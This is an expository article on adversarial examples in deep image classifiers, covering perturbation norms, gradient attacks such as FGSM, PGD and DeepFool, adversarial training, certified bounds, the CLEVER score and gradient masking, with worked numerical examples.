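# Adversarial examples and the limits of input-domain robustness measures in deep vision networks

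## What an adversarial example is and what an input-domain measure records

An adversarial example is an input altered by a small, deliberately chosen change so that a neural network misclassifies it. In the best-known cases, someone adds a faint pattern to the pixels of a photograph that a network labels correctly, and the network then gives it a different label, often with high confidence, although a person sees no difference. Researchers first described the effect in deep networks in 2013 and have not yet eliminated it. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) judge that networks remain far less robust than human sight.

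Researchers need a score to compare networks or to tell whether a defence works. The usual scores depend on how much pixel values must change to cause an error. They are based on a geometric picture of what a network does with an image.

### Images as points

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high, the usual input size for ImageNet, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. With each value as a coordinate, the picture is one point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and the version from its 2012 competition has 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes. Much of the research on robustness instead uses CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten classes with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values each, because experiments on it take far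 less computation. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale that range to run from 0 to 1, so they write a change of four steps as 4/255.

A classifier turns the point into one number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. A loss function measures how badly the outputs fit the correct label. The most common one, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. The attacker's main tool is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each of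 the 150,528 input values, the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient.

The predictions divide the space into regions, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class switches. This boundary is far from an ordinary picture in most random directions. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues explain in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) that only random noise of very large variance changes a typical network's prediction. But almost every picture has some direction in which the boundary is very close, and an attack is a method for finding that direction.

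### What counts as small

Researchers mostly measure the size of a change with the Lp norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and L0 is the number of values changed (L0 is not strictly a norm, though it is usually called one). The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest change that an attack may make, measured in the chosen norm. For a picture x with correct label y, an adversarial example is a point x + δ that the network does not label y, where the size of δ is at most ε.

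*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes the norm and the radius in the specification of robustness, so a claim that a network is robust is incomplete without them. Neither L-infinity nor L2 matches human perception exactly. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used a limit on the L-infinity norm as a stand-in for looking the same to a person, and called better notions of similarity an important direction for later work.

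The threat model specifies which changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients, while in a black-box attack the attacker has no such access. Threat models also differ in how much control the attacker has over the input. Early work assumed that the attacker could feed exact pixel values to the network. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) dropped that assumption in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone, and found that an ImageNet network still misclassified a large fraction of the photographs.

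Definitions also differ over what counts as an error. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, set out three that researchers use. An error occurs when the prediction changes, when it is wrong for the altered picture, or when it differs from the correct label of the original picture. The three definitions nearly coincide if the network is accurate and the change is too small to alter what the picture shows, but they diverge when the budget is large enough to turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another.

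### The first reports and the linear explanation

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than deep vision networks. In 2004, spammers were already getting past linear filters by adding innocent words to their messages. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported such attacks on deep networks, and introduced the term "adversarial example", in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest L2 change that produces a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel value in its valid range, and solved this problem approximately with L-BFGS, a general optimisation method. They altered photographs so that AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, labelled them "ostrich", with an average distortion of 0.0065. They also found that an image made to mislead one network often misleads another with a different architecture or different training data, and that larger random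 noise causes far fewer errors.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Earlier researchers had guessed that the cause was the networks' extreme nonlinearity. The argument starts from a linear score, the sum of each pixel value times a weight. Adding a change δ to the image shifts the score by the sum of each weight times its part of δ. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, an attacker can increase the score most by raising every value with a positive weight and lowering every value with a negative weight, each by the full ε. With n weights of average size m, the score rises by ε × m × n.

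Suppose a linear score has 150,528 weights, one per pixel value and each of size 0.01, and the L-infinity budget is 4/255. No pixel value moves by more than 1.6% of its range, and each contributes less than 0.0002 to the shift in the score. When every change pushes the score in the same direction, the contributions add up to 150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255, or about 23.6. If the score is the difference between two logits, a shift of that size multiplies the odds between the two classes by nearly 18 billion. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.06.

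The arithmetic depends heavily on the number of dimensions, as the same calculation for a CIFAR-10 picture makes plain:

| Every pixel value changes by 4/255 | CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | ImageNet (150,528 values) |
|---|---|---|
| L2 length of the change | 0.87 | 6.1 |
| Shift in score, signs matched to weights of 0.01 | 0.48 | 23.6 |
| Typical shift in score, random signs | 0.009 | 0.06 |

As the L2 lengths in the table show, L2 budgets for images of different sizes are not directly comparable. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) explain in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that an Lp budget has to grow as the number of dimensions to the power 1/p to keep the typical change per pixel value constant. An L2 budget of 0.87 on CIFAR-10 therefore corresponds to 6.1 on ImageNet. Even after this conversion, L2 and L-infinity budgets allow different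 changes. An L2 budget of 6.1 would let an attacker take 37 pixel values from zero to full brightness and leave the rest untouched, which an L-infinity budget of 4/255 forbids. That change would shift the linear score above by only 0.37.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also corrected the linear argument. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted that vulnerability grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions. In real networks, however, the typical weight shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of inputs, so vulnerability grows only with the square root. In the example, if weights are 0.01 at ImageNet size, they are 0.07 at CIFAR-10 size, and the CIFAR-10 shift becomes 3.4. The larger image is then seven times as vulnerable, rather than forty-nine times as the uncorrected argument predicts. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the square-root growth for many standard architectures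 before training. In their experiments it persisted after training, though strong penalties on large gradients weakened and eventually removed it.

Researchers dispute how literally to take the word "linear". Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning the input space splits into many pieces and the network is exactly linear inside each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traces the straight line from a picture to its adversarial version and finds that it crosses many pieces, more densely than lines in random directions do. The paper treats this as a refutation of the linear explanation. The finding does refute the claim that the network is one linear function around the picture, but a count of pieces doesn't show how much the slope changes from one piece to the next. In the experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the linear term accounted for most of the rise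 in loss under attack, so the linear explanation seems to hold as an approximation of the total effect. There are rival explanations, such as the one in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), which attributes adversarial examples to a tilted boundary close to the data.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the effect of dimension directly by shrinking high-resolution photographs to a series of smaller sizes, which reduced the number of values but kept the content the same. Across a range of architectures, including some built for robustness, attacks needed less distortion to reach a fixed success rate as resolution increased. Several theorems derive such a result from the geometry of high-dimensional space, but they assume that the images of a class spread out widely in that space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real classes instead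 occupy a rapidly shrinking share of it as dimension increases. They leave open whether the cause is the interaction between geometry and data or the design of the networks.

### From one gradient step to many

A deep network has no single list of weights to match signs against, but its gradient at a given picture can serve instead. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

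x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L is the loss, ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the image, and "sign" replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1. Every pixel value moves by the full budget, ε, in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, to change the prediction of GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, on an ImageNet image.

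One long step relies on the gradient at the starting point, but the gradient changes along the way, so Kurakin and colleagues took many short steps and recomputed the gradient at each. After every step, their basic iterative method (BIM) clips the pixel values so that none differs from the original by more than ε. They tested both methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with the network Inception v3. FGSM halved the share of correct top predictions at a budget of only 2/255, but larger budgets, up to 32/255, reduced it almost no further. Kurakin and colleagues observed that FGSM at large budgets obscures the picture with noise, while the iterative methods find finer changes that leave its content intact and cause more errors.

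Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, adds a random start. The attack begins at a random point within the budget and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π moves the result back to the nearest point within the budget. For L-infinity, Π is the same clipping as in BIM. To see whether the random start mattered, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around each of several test pictures. The runs ended in different places with very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no attack limited to gradients would do much better than PGD, while granting that isolated worse points might exist.

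### Adversarial training

A network trained only on ordinary images is called undefended. The main defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images so that it learns to classify them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed FGSM images into the training of a network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and its error rate on such images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained with random noise of the same maximum size instead, the error rate stayed between 86% and 91%, as expected from the linear example.

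Mądry and colleagues gave the method its usual mathematical form, a minimum over a maximum:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ within the budget ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change that most increases the loss of a network with weights θ. The outer minimum is the training, which finds weights that keep even that loss low. Each training step runs PGD on a batch of pictures and then updates the weights using the altered pictures. The network's robustness depends heavily on the strength of the inner attack. At large budgets, networks trained on FGSM images learned to handle the narrow set of changes that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD.

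On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the best network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images, 56.1% under FGSM, and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. They called this robustness significant but far from satisfactory. The same architecture with ordinary training correctly classified 95.2% of unaltered images.

### What the size of a change leaves out

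An input-domain measure scores robustness by the size of the change to the pixels. One such measure is the minimal perturbation, the smallest change, measured in a stated norm, that alters the network's prediction for a given image. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) treats finding it as an optimisation problem with misclassification as the constraint. Another is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every change up to a fixed size.

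Two changes of the same size in every Lp norm can shift the linear score by very different amounts. Changing every pixel value by 4/255 shifts it by 23.6 when the signs of the changes match those of the weights, and by about 0.06 when the signs are random. Input-domain measures handle this by considering only the worst direction. If one network misclassifies a picture after an L2 change of 1.0 along a single narrow direction, and another does so along thousands of directions, the minimal perturbation is 1.0 for both. Accuracy under attack is coarser still, because it records only whether an input crossed the boundary. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) makes this limit explicit.

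An Lp norm is an imperfect guide to what a person sees. An attack-geometry measure concerns the attack instead, and is defined by the path, directions or regions that the attack exploits. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometrical Approach to Evaluate the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, calculate the time an attack needs by dividing the gap between two class outputs by the speed at which the attack closes it. Other researchers count the independent directions that lead to an error. Salvatore and colleagues estimate the dimension of the region that a network confidently assigns to a class, reasoning that when such a region fills most of the space, every picture lies close to it.

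## Distance to the decision boundary and how it is estimated

The minimal perturbation is the distance from a picture to the nearest point that the network labels differently. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define it for the L2 norm as

Δ(x) = min ‖δ‖₂ such that k(x + δ) ≠ k(x)

where k(x) is the label that the network predicts for the picture x. Any other norm can take the place of L2. To score a whole network, they divide each distance by the L2 length of the picture itself and average the results over a test set. The same distances also determine robust accuracy, since a correctly labelled picture withstands a budget only if its distance exceeds it.

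### Why nobody computes it exactly

Most image networks are built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If we fix every unit in one of its two states, the network becomes linear and a standard solver can find the nearest error. The 2017 paper *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* describes this approach, called case-splitting, and identifies the number of cases as the bottleneck. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰.

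*Reluplex* (2017) proves that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so the worst-case running time of every known method grows faster than any polynomial in the network's size. The Reluplex algorithm delays splitting a unit into its active and inactive cases until it has to. Even so, it can take several hours to find the minimal perturbation of one input to a network with five inputs and 300 neurons, according to *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). Integer programming can handle medium-sized networks, but it is much slower on normally trained networks than on those trained to be easy to verify.

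Approximating the distance is also hard. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound on the L1 distance within a factor of about ln n of the true value, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, that factor is about nine.

Researchers put upper and lower bounds on the distance from an input to the decision boundary. Any adversarial example gives an upper bound. If a change of length 0.55 causes an error, the nearest error is at most 0.55 away. A lower bound is much harder to get, because it requires a proof that no change up to some length causes an error.

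### Upper bounds from attacks

DeepFool is an attack designed to keep the upper bound tight. It builds on a case with an exact answer. If a linear score w·x + b decides between two classes by its sign, the boundary is a flat plane, and the distance to it is the size of the score divided by ‖w‖₂. The shortest change points straight at the plane. With more than two classes there is one plane for each rival class j, at a distance of

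(f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖∇f_c(x) − ∇f_j(x)‖₂

where f_c is the logit of the predicted class. The numerator is the output gap, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which a small change to the pixels can close it.

A deep network isn't linear, so DeepFool treats it as linear around the current point and repeats the calculation:

1. Compute the ratio for every rival class and pick the smallest.
2. Move the picture to that class's plane.
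3. If the label has not changed, recompute the logits and gradients at the new point and go back to the first step.
4. Once the picture reaches the boundary, lengthen the total change by 2% to push it across.

For example, a picture might have a logit of 9 for "tabby cat", 7 for "lynx" and 6 for "red fox", with gradient differences of length 2.5 for lynx and 6 for fox. The lynx plane is then 2 / 2.5 = 0.8 away and the fox plane 3 / 6 = 0.5 away, so DeepFool steps toward fox, although lynx is the runner-up. If the fox logit still trails by 0.2 after that step and the gradient difference there has length 5, a second step of 0.2 / 5 = 0.04 closes the gap. If both steps are in the same direction, the total distance is 0.54, or 0.55 with the final 2% overshoot.

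Changing the denominator extends the method to other norms. For L-infinity, the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the gradient difference. In the earlier linear example, 150,528 weights of 0.01 add up to 1,505, so a gap of 23.6 puts the boundary at a distance of 23.6 / 1,505 ≈ 4/255, as expected.

On ImageNet, DeepFool changed CaffeNet's prediction with a perturbation averaging 0.27% of the image's L2 norm, and GoogLeNet's with one averaging 0.19%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared this with FGSM, using the smallest budget that misled the network on 90% of images. FGSM gave 3.5% for CaffeNet and 4.7% for GoogLeNet, which are 13 and 25 times the DeepFool values. GoogLeNet therefore looks more robust than CaffeNet under FGSM but less robust under DeepFool. Measuring in L2 puts FGSM at some disadvantage, because its single step is suited to L-infinity. In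 L-infinity on MNIST and CIFAR-10, FGSM's estimates were about two to three times DeepFool's.

DeepFool usually finished in fewer than three iterations, but it is greedy and not guaranteed to find the nearest error. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published CW, a slower but stronger attack that minimises the length of the change plus a penalty for failing to produce the wanted label. Any distance found by an attack is an upper bound, which a better attack could lower.

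### Lower bounds from certificates

A certificate proves that no change up to a stated length, called the certified radius, alters the prediction. Bound propagation, one family of certification methods, starts from the set of all images within a given distance of the original and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's value. If the lower bound on the predicted class's logit exceeds the upper bound on every other logit, the image has no adversarial example within that distance.

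The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example in which two inputs, a and b, each lie between −1 and 1. One neuron computes a + b and another a − b, so each lies between −2 and 2. The next neuron adds them to get 2a, which also lies between −2 and 2. Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, treats the two neurons as independent and gives a range of −4 to 4. The CROWN method avoids this by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the original input, and encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines.

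Both methods are sound, meaning they never certify a picture that has an adversarial example within the budget, but they often fail to give an answer. Verifiers that must give an answer split the undecided ReLUs into cases, which makes the running time exponential again. On very small networks, the linear bounds of Weng and colleagues were two to three times smaller than the exact distances from Reluplex, but more than 10,000 times faster to compute.

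These methods have improved considerably since 2018, though mostly on small images. The verifier α,β-CROWN won the yearly verification competition from 2021 to 2024. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which the organisers ran every tool on the same hardware to compare speed and scalability. Memory is a major limit, because the weights and the matrices of linear bounds normally have to fit on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the weights across two processors and obtained a complete proof for a residual network on CIFAR-100, but ImageNet images have 49 times as many values as those in CIFAR-100.

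#### Networks with a known steepest slope

A certificate can also be computed from the Lipschitz constant, which is the most a function's output can change per unit of distance between inputs. If the gap between two logits is 3 and can't shrink faster than 6 per unit, no input change shorter than 0.5 can close it. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that once the constant is known, a certificate takes one run of the network. Almost every standard network without attention layers has such a constant. The easy way to bound it is to multiply together the most that each layer can stretch a change in its input, but in deep networks the product is so big that the certified radius is close to zero.

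Some researchers therefore design networks whose Lipschitz constant is fixed at 1. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained such networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet and raised certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks. That radius is small, because a change of length 1 spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values moves each by about two thirds of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. On CIFAR-10, whose images are smaller, a radius of about 36/255 gives the same change per value. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a network with a certified accuracy of 70.6% at that radius and 42.5% at three times that radius.

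#### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing replaces the network with an average over noise. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of a picture, runs the original network on each, and returns the most frequent label. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) states the guarantee: the smoothed prediction is constant within an L2 radius around the picture. The paper *Position* (2025) gives the radius as

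r = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where p₁ is a lower confidence bound on the probability of the top label, p₂ an upper bound on that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. If the top label wins only 80% of the time and the runner-up takes the rest, it falls to 0.42. The probabilities come from sampling, so the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

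The formula uses only those probabilities, so smoothing works with any classifier, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains, and the computation it needs doesn't grow prohibitively with the size of the network. But smoothing can certify almost nothing for a classifier that wasn't trained on noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that an earlier smoothing method, tested on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 0.5, had a certified accuracy of 55.7% when the base network was trained on noisy pictures and 10.6% when it was not, about what guessing among ten classes achieves. The paper's own method is nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing and certifies more pictures on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

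Smoothing and Lipschitz networks have the best certified results for L2, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), and both work at ImageNet scale. However, smoothing certifies a noise-averaged version of a network, and the Lipschitz approach certifies a specially designed network. Neither gives a useful lower bound for an ordinary, unmodified ImageNet network.

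### CLEVER

CLEVER is an attempt to estimate that missing lower bound. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced it as the first robustness score that needs no attack and can handle large ImageNet networks. (The name is short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness.)

The derivation starts from the gap g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x) between the predicted class and a rival. Let L be the steepest slope of g anywhere within a ball of radius R around the picture. A change of length ‖δ‖ can then lower the gap by at most L × ‖δ‖, so

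g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L · ‖δ‖

The right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is less than g(x) / L, so the rival can't overtake the predicted class within that distance. The lower bound is therefore the smaller of g(x) / L and R, since the argument covers only the ball of radius R. The bound against every rival is the smallest of these values over all the other classes. The slope is the length of the gradient of g, measured in L2 for L2 distances and as a sum of absolute values for L-infinity distances. Weng and colleagues also extended the proof to ReLU networks, whose gradient doesn't exist at the kinks.

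DeepFool's first step uses the same ratio, but with the slope at the picture itself. The lower bound requires the steepest slope in the whole ball, which CLEVER estimates because no one can search a ball in 150,528 dimensions. It draws 1,024 random points in the ball, computes the slope at each by backpropagation, keeps the largest, and does this for 500 batches. The largest of all these slopes would probably be too low, since the true maximum could lie between the samples, so CLEVER uses extreme value theory to correct it. Under mild conditions, the maxima of large batches follow one of three families of distributions, and the reverse Weibull family is the natural choice when the quantity has a finite ceiling. CLEVER fits this distribution to the 500 batch maxima and takes its upper end-point as the estimate of L.

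In the tabby example, the gap to fox is 3 and the slope at the picture is 6. Suppose the batch maxima cluster between 6.8 and 7.4 and the fitted end-point is 7.5. The CLEVER score for fox is then 3 / 7.5 = 0.4. For lynx, a gap of 2 and an end-point of 2.9 give 0.69. The picture's score is the smaller of the two, 0.4. Together with DeepFool's 0.55, this suggests that the nearest error is between 0.4 and 0.55 away. But if the ball contains a small region with a slope of 10 that the sampling missed, the guaranteed distance is only 0.3.

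Weng and colleagues checked the fit with a statistical test, which failed to reject the reverse Weibull shape for at least 98% of the ImageNet pictures. This supports the fit to the sampled slopes, but is little evidence about steep spots too small for any sample to hit. Sampling from a ball also calls for caution because, in so many dimensions, almost every random point in it lies close to its surface. With R = 5, the samples come from about five units away from the picture, while the nearest errors in these networks are typically less than one unit away.

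The ImageNet experiments covered 100 pictures and three undefended networks. For each picture, Weng and colleagues compared the L2 score with the change that CW needed to reach a randomly chosen class and to reach the runner-up:

| Network | Random class: CW | Random class: CLEVER | Runner-up: CW | Runner-up: CLEVER | Pictures where CLEVER exceeds CW (random class) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 0.287 | 0.234 | 23% |
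| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 0.212 | 0.134 | 2% |
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 0.190 | 0.144 | 2% |

On average the score is below the attack's distance, as a lower bound should be. When it exceeds that distance on a picture, it fails as a lower bound, because the attack has found an error inside the supposedly safe radius. This happened on nearly a quarter of the pictures for Inception v3, though Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small. Their averages only loosely support their description of the score as well aligned with attack results. For random classes, ResNet-50 ranks first and Inception v3 last by CW distance, while the CLEVER scores put the three networks in exactly the opposite order. In L-infinity the gap between score and attack distance is wider, with scores of about 0.002 against distances of 0.010 to 0.012.

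Computing the score is feasible but slow. One batch took 8.9 seconds for Inception v3 on a graphics card of the time, so 500 batches take over an hour for one picture and one rival class. Weng and colleagues found that 50 to 100 batches usually gave much the same result.

### Gradient masking

CLEVER, DeepFool and PGD all depend on gradients. Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients mislead an attack or an estimate, making the network look more robust than it is.

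Suppose a classifier takes a single input between 0 and 1, multiplies it by 100 to get a score, and changes its label when the score drops below 48. At an input of 0.50, the score is 50, which is 2 above the threshold, and the slope is 100, so the boundary is 2 / 100 = 0.02 away. If the classifier first rounds the input to the nearest hundredth, the score changes only in steps and the gradient is zero almost everywhere, including at 0.50. An attack that follows the gradient then leaves the input unchanged, and dividing the gap by the slope gives an infinite distance. But any input below 0.475 still rounds to 0.47 or less and changes the label, so the true distance has grown only from 0.02 to 0.025.

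Many published defences worked in roughly this way. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018, all of which claimed, but did not certify, robustness to white-box attackers. Seven of them relied on masked gradients. Some made gradients useless with operations such as rounding, some randomised the input or the network, and some ran so many computations in sequence that the gradient vanished or exploded. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the budgets the defenders had set. Accuracy fell to 0% for both defences that claimed robustness on ImageNet. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that didn't rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031.

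Athalye and colleagues used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) against rounding and similar steps. The attack runs the network with rounding included, but computes the gradient as if the rounding step passed its input through unchanged. This restores the slope of 100 in the example above. They averaged the gradient over many random draws for randomised defences.

They also listed warning signs of masking: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, random search finds errors that gradient-based attacks miss, attacks fail with an unlimited budget, or a larger budget doesn't make them more successful. Other researchers began to treat a clean result on this list as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that the signs don't cover every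 case of masking, so the list isn't a conclusive test. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes to measure it.

### The dispute over CLEVER

Attacks are often criticized for overestimating the distance to the decision boundary when they fail. Goodfellow (2018) argued in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that gradient masking makes CLEVER overestimate it too. He answered the claim that CLEVER avoids this problem by writing that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound".

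Goodfellow's counterexample is a staircase function with 255 steps, placed in front of an ordinary network. It barely affects the predictions because image files store only 256 levels. But its gradient is zero at almost every point, so every gradient CLEVER samples is zero and the score rises to its maximum, R. The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions with sudden jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a very steep ramp, which satisfies the theory, and made the ramps so narrow that random samples almost never land on one. He added that numerical rounding can also flatten gradients unintentionally, for instance when a sigmoid unit saturates. CLEVER doesn't detect this, so a user with a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

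Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that CLEVER is a tool for the network's designers, who know which processing steps the network contains and can use BPDA to handle a staircase function. The score also uses logits rather than softmax probabilities, which avoids one common kind of saturation, and it samples many points, which should help it escape a small region of masked gradients. They tested BPDA on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet network, by adding either colour reduction or JPEG compression before the network and scoring it on 100 pictures. With a randomly chosen target class, the average L2 score was 0.356 for the plain network, 0.262 with colours reduced to three bits per channel, and 0.278 with JPEG compression. Both steps lowered the score, whereas masked gradients would have raised it sharply.

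The reply deals with masking that the user knows about, a case Goodfellow had already granted. He wrote that CLEVER may give reasonable estimates if the user recognises the problem and removes the staircase. His point that CLEVER can fail without the user noticing still stands, and the original CLEVER experiments contain a possible instance. On MNIST, Weng and colleagues tested a network with bounded ReLUs, which are flat above a cap as well as below zero. With random target classes, the average L2 score rose from 1.23 for the ordinary network to 2.57, while the average distance the CW attack needed fell slightly, from 2.01 to 1.92. CLEVER's supposed lower bound was therefore above CW's upper bound even on average. Flat gradients would explain this, although nobody in the dispute raised the case. In their paper on certified bounds for ReLU networks, Weng and colleagues call CLEVER an estimate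 without certificates, which seems right. Low scores are useful evidence of weakness, but a strong attack is needed to back up a high one.

### What one distance leaves out

Even an exact distance describes only the nearest error. It is the same whether one direction or thousands lead to an error at that distance, but the number of directions matters when an attack doesn't follow the shortest route. Suppose two networks both have an error exactly 0.4 away from the same picture. In one, the boundary is flat, and an attack at 30 degrees to the shortest route crosses it after 0.46. In the other, the boundary comes within 0.4 only at the tip of a thin spike, and the rest of it is three units away. The same attack misses the spike and has to travel more than six times as far.

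The distance also doesn't measure how hard the nearest error is to find. If the gap between two logits shrinks steadily all the way to the boundary, DeepFool reaches it in two or three steps. But the gap may stay level for most of the way and then drop sharply, so that gradients near the image give little indication of which direction leads to the boundary. The slope in CLEVER's ratio is the steepest anywhere in the ball, and an attack may never pass through the point where it occurs. Wang and colleagues' converging time instead uses the speed of an actual attack.

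## Accuracy at a fixed budget and why rankings change with it

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every change within a fixed budget. It is easier to measure than the distance to the decision boundary because the evaluator only has to find out whether an error exists within the budget for each image. Images that the network mislabels without any change also count as errors.

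In practice, researchers attack a network and count the images it still classifies correctly. An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so this count gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Certificates give a lower bound, but it is often far too low. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) therefore bases its public leaderboard on upper bounds alone. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standard benchmark of adversarial robustness and notes that it lists no undefended networks for comparison.

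### AutoAttack

RobustBench computes its scores with AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They wanted a test that gives reliable results without any tuning, since PGD can fail if the user picks a poor step size or if the gradient of the loss vanishes. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, and each one receives only the pictures on which the earlier ones failed:

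1. Auto-PGD (APGD) with the cross-entropy loss. The step size starts at twice the budget. At set checkpoints the attack halves it if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, and then continues from the best point so far.
2. APGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
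3. FAB, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error, aimed at the same nine classes.
4. Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes, uses no gradients and may query the network 5,000 times.

For a correctly labelled picture, the basic form of the DLR loss is

DLR = −(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three largest logits in descending order. The earlier example had logits of 9 for "tabby cat", 7 for "lynx" and 6 for "red fox", which gives −2/3. If the network's designer multiplies all logits by 100, every prediction stays the same and so does the DLR loss. But the softmax probability of "lynx" drops from about 11% to roughly e⁻²⁰⁰, which a 32-bit number rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then comes out as zero, which is a case of gradient masking.

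Croce and Hein found published defences with this kind of weakness. One CIFAR-10 network kept 79.7% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but only 41.2% with DLR, and another fell from 89.5% to zero. On a third network, FAB produced no errors, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.3% to 20.4%. No single attack was reliable on every network, which is the main argument for using several.

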